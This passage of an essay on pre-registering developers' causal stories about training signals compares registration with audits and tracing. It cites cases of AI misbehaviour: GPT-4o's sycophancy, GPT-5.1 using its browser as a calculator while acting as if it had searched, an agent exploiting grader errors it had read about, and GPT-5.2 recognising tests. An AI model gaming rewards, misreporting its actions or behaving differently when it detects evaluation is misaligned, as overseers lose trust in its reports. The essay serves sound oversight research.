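Scale is a more practical problem. A large model learns from many signals, and they can interact, as they did when GPT-4o became sycophantic. With 20 signals there are 190 possible pairs, too many to register separately. But training uses the combined reward, so developers can test whether flattery or extra length raises the total, and examine individual signals only if it does. They could also write full registrations for signals that depend on human or AI judgment, and only a few lines for a program that checks arithmetic. The short entries would miss some faults, since even a simple checker can have loopholes.

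Developers also change signals during a run, and a story they have amended thirty times may end up predicting nothing. The philosopher Imre Lakatos held that a change to a theory is progress only if the new version predicts some new fact. The same rule would work for registrations. If a model starts to pad its answers and the developers blame one type of question, their amendment should predict something they haven't yet checked, for example that the padding will stop when they remove those questions.

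### Secrecy and contamination

A registration describes how a company trains its models, which competitors would like to know, and lists weaknesses that the company suspects in its grader. The company can keep the text private and publish only its hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, so the company can later prove that it hasn't changed the text. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the text. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used this method to lock its predictions, its pass and fail criteria, its prompts and the programs that judged the answers. An automatic check recalculated the hash whenever anyone changed the project's files.

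Publishing only a hash would let a company cheat. It could write ten contradictory stories, publish a hash of each, and later reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, an outside body would have to number and date every entry, and an auditor would have to see all of them. The auditor would also need evidence of when training began. If the company never opens the file, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the story was right.

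Publishing the full text creates another problem, because future models may learn from it. Developers train models on text from the internet, which could include a registration that lists what a grader might mistakenly reward. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, synthetic documents about graders changed how models wrote code. The model in Anthropic's auditing game exploited errors that it had encountered only in written descriptions. Those researchers wrote large numbers of documents, so a few registrations would probably have less effect, but how much less is unknown.

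Keeping a registration private until training ends would protect the model it describes, but not later models. It would not stop a model from recognizing the tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each set of traditional tests, including two sets that OpenAI had never published, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. It seemed to rely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labeled the simulated conversations as tests at a rate much closer to the rate for real ones. Developers who worry about recognition would therefore gain more from realistic tests than from secret ones, though secrecy still helps keep beliefs about the grader out of the training data.

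### Open-ended audits and later tracing

Instead of registering causal stories, developers could spend the time auditing the finished model for anything odd. Such an audit can find faults that no registration would list. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed this before release. But the behavior was fairly common and they tested the audit in hindsight, so the result is weak evidence about rarer or subtler faults. The fault was also hard to forecast even once it was known. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2.

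An audit that samples ordinary conversations will usually miss rare faults. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of including it. Developers who suspect the failure can instead build the situation that would trigger it. Audits can also miss behavior that looks normal but has the wrong cause. An auditor who watched the CoinRun agent on its original levels would have seen it collect coins and had no reason to worry. If the developers had registered "go right" as a rival explanation, the auditor would have known to move the coin.

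Auditors can also find faults that aren't there. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* warns that enough optimization pressure might make any model look misaligned. AISI lists when a test has become too adversarial as an open problem. An auditor who reports the worst answer from a thousand prompts has the same problem as a researcher who reports the best of twenty analyses. Auditors could register in advance how hard they will try to make the model misbehave and what they will count as a failure, then label anything else they find as exploratory.

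An audit can produce a warning that nobody knows how to weigh, such as the expert testers' impression that GPT-4o felt slightly off. If the developer had registered a limit on agreement with mistaken users, a test might have shown that the model exceeded it. But someone would have had to think of that limit beforehand, while the testers noticed the problem without a list of things to check.

The other alternative is to wait for a fault and trace it to its cause. This saves work on signals that never cause trouble and can deal with faults that appear only when millions of people use a model. OpenAI says its search for the source of the goblins also gave it new tools for auditing models. But it found the source too late for the next model. Tracing also depends on somebody noticing the fault, which is unlikely if a model gives good answers only because it expects a grader to reward them.

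Registration is weakest at finding surprises, and the forecasting evidence suggests that what models learn is often surprising. If a developer has time for only one of these methods, a broad audit would probably find more faults. Registration makes more sense as an addition, because it can make some of the developer's existing tests also test the developer's understanding.

### A private note, a sealed record or a public registry

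Developers could register their stories in ways that differ greatly in cost and in what outsiders can learn.

| Form | Who bears the cost | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Private note for each signal | The developers | Whether their own expectations come true |
| Sealed record opened to an auditor | The developers and whoever pays the auditor | Whether the story came first and the report is complete |
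| Public registry | The developers, the registry and anyone who checks the entries | How often different companies and kinds of signal fail |

A private note could fit on one page, naming the intended feature, the main alternatives and one result that would change the team's mind. Chan suggests that developers can start with low-stakes internal predictions and vary how much time and information the predictors get. A company that kept such notes for a year would learn which kinds of training signal its staff misjudge. But outsiders would learn nothing from private notes, and a team under pressure could ignore a failed prediction or quietly rewrite the note.

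A sealed record makes it possible to detect whether a developer has quietly rewritten its story. It takes more work because the auditor has to understand the training methods, see every entry and check at least some of the tests. The auditor could also compare the story with other facts about the training run. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests comparing the capability a developer expects with the planned computation, training time and amount of data. Similarly, an auditor might check whether the training questions include the cases that the causal story relies on. The public would still have to trust the auditor, and an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may be reluctant to report a failure.

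A public registry would let researchers compare companies and study questions that no single company can answer, such as whether rewards based on users' ratings go wrong more often than others. It would also give up the most secrecy and carry the highest risk of contamination. Companies might respond by writing vaguer stories, which would make the registry less informative than a good sealed record.

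A registry would also need people to use and check it, and AI researchers have little practice at this. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes pre-registration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", and the AAAI article found that none of the twenty journals it surveyed supports registered reports. But *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting how AI tests were made, includes a question about whether a test's developers publicly registered its design before building it. Adding a similar question about training signals would be a small step toward a registry.

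Delaying publication could reduce some of the drawbacks of registration. Developers might file the full text before training and have the registry publish it a year after the model's release, when the details are less useful to competitors. The test questions could stay private for longer, because later models may read whatever the registry publishes.
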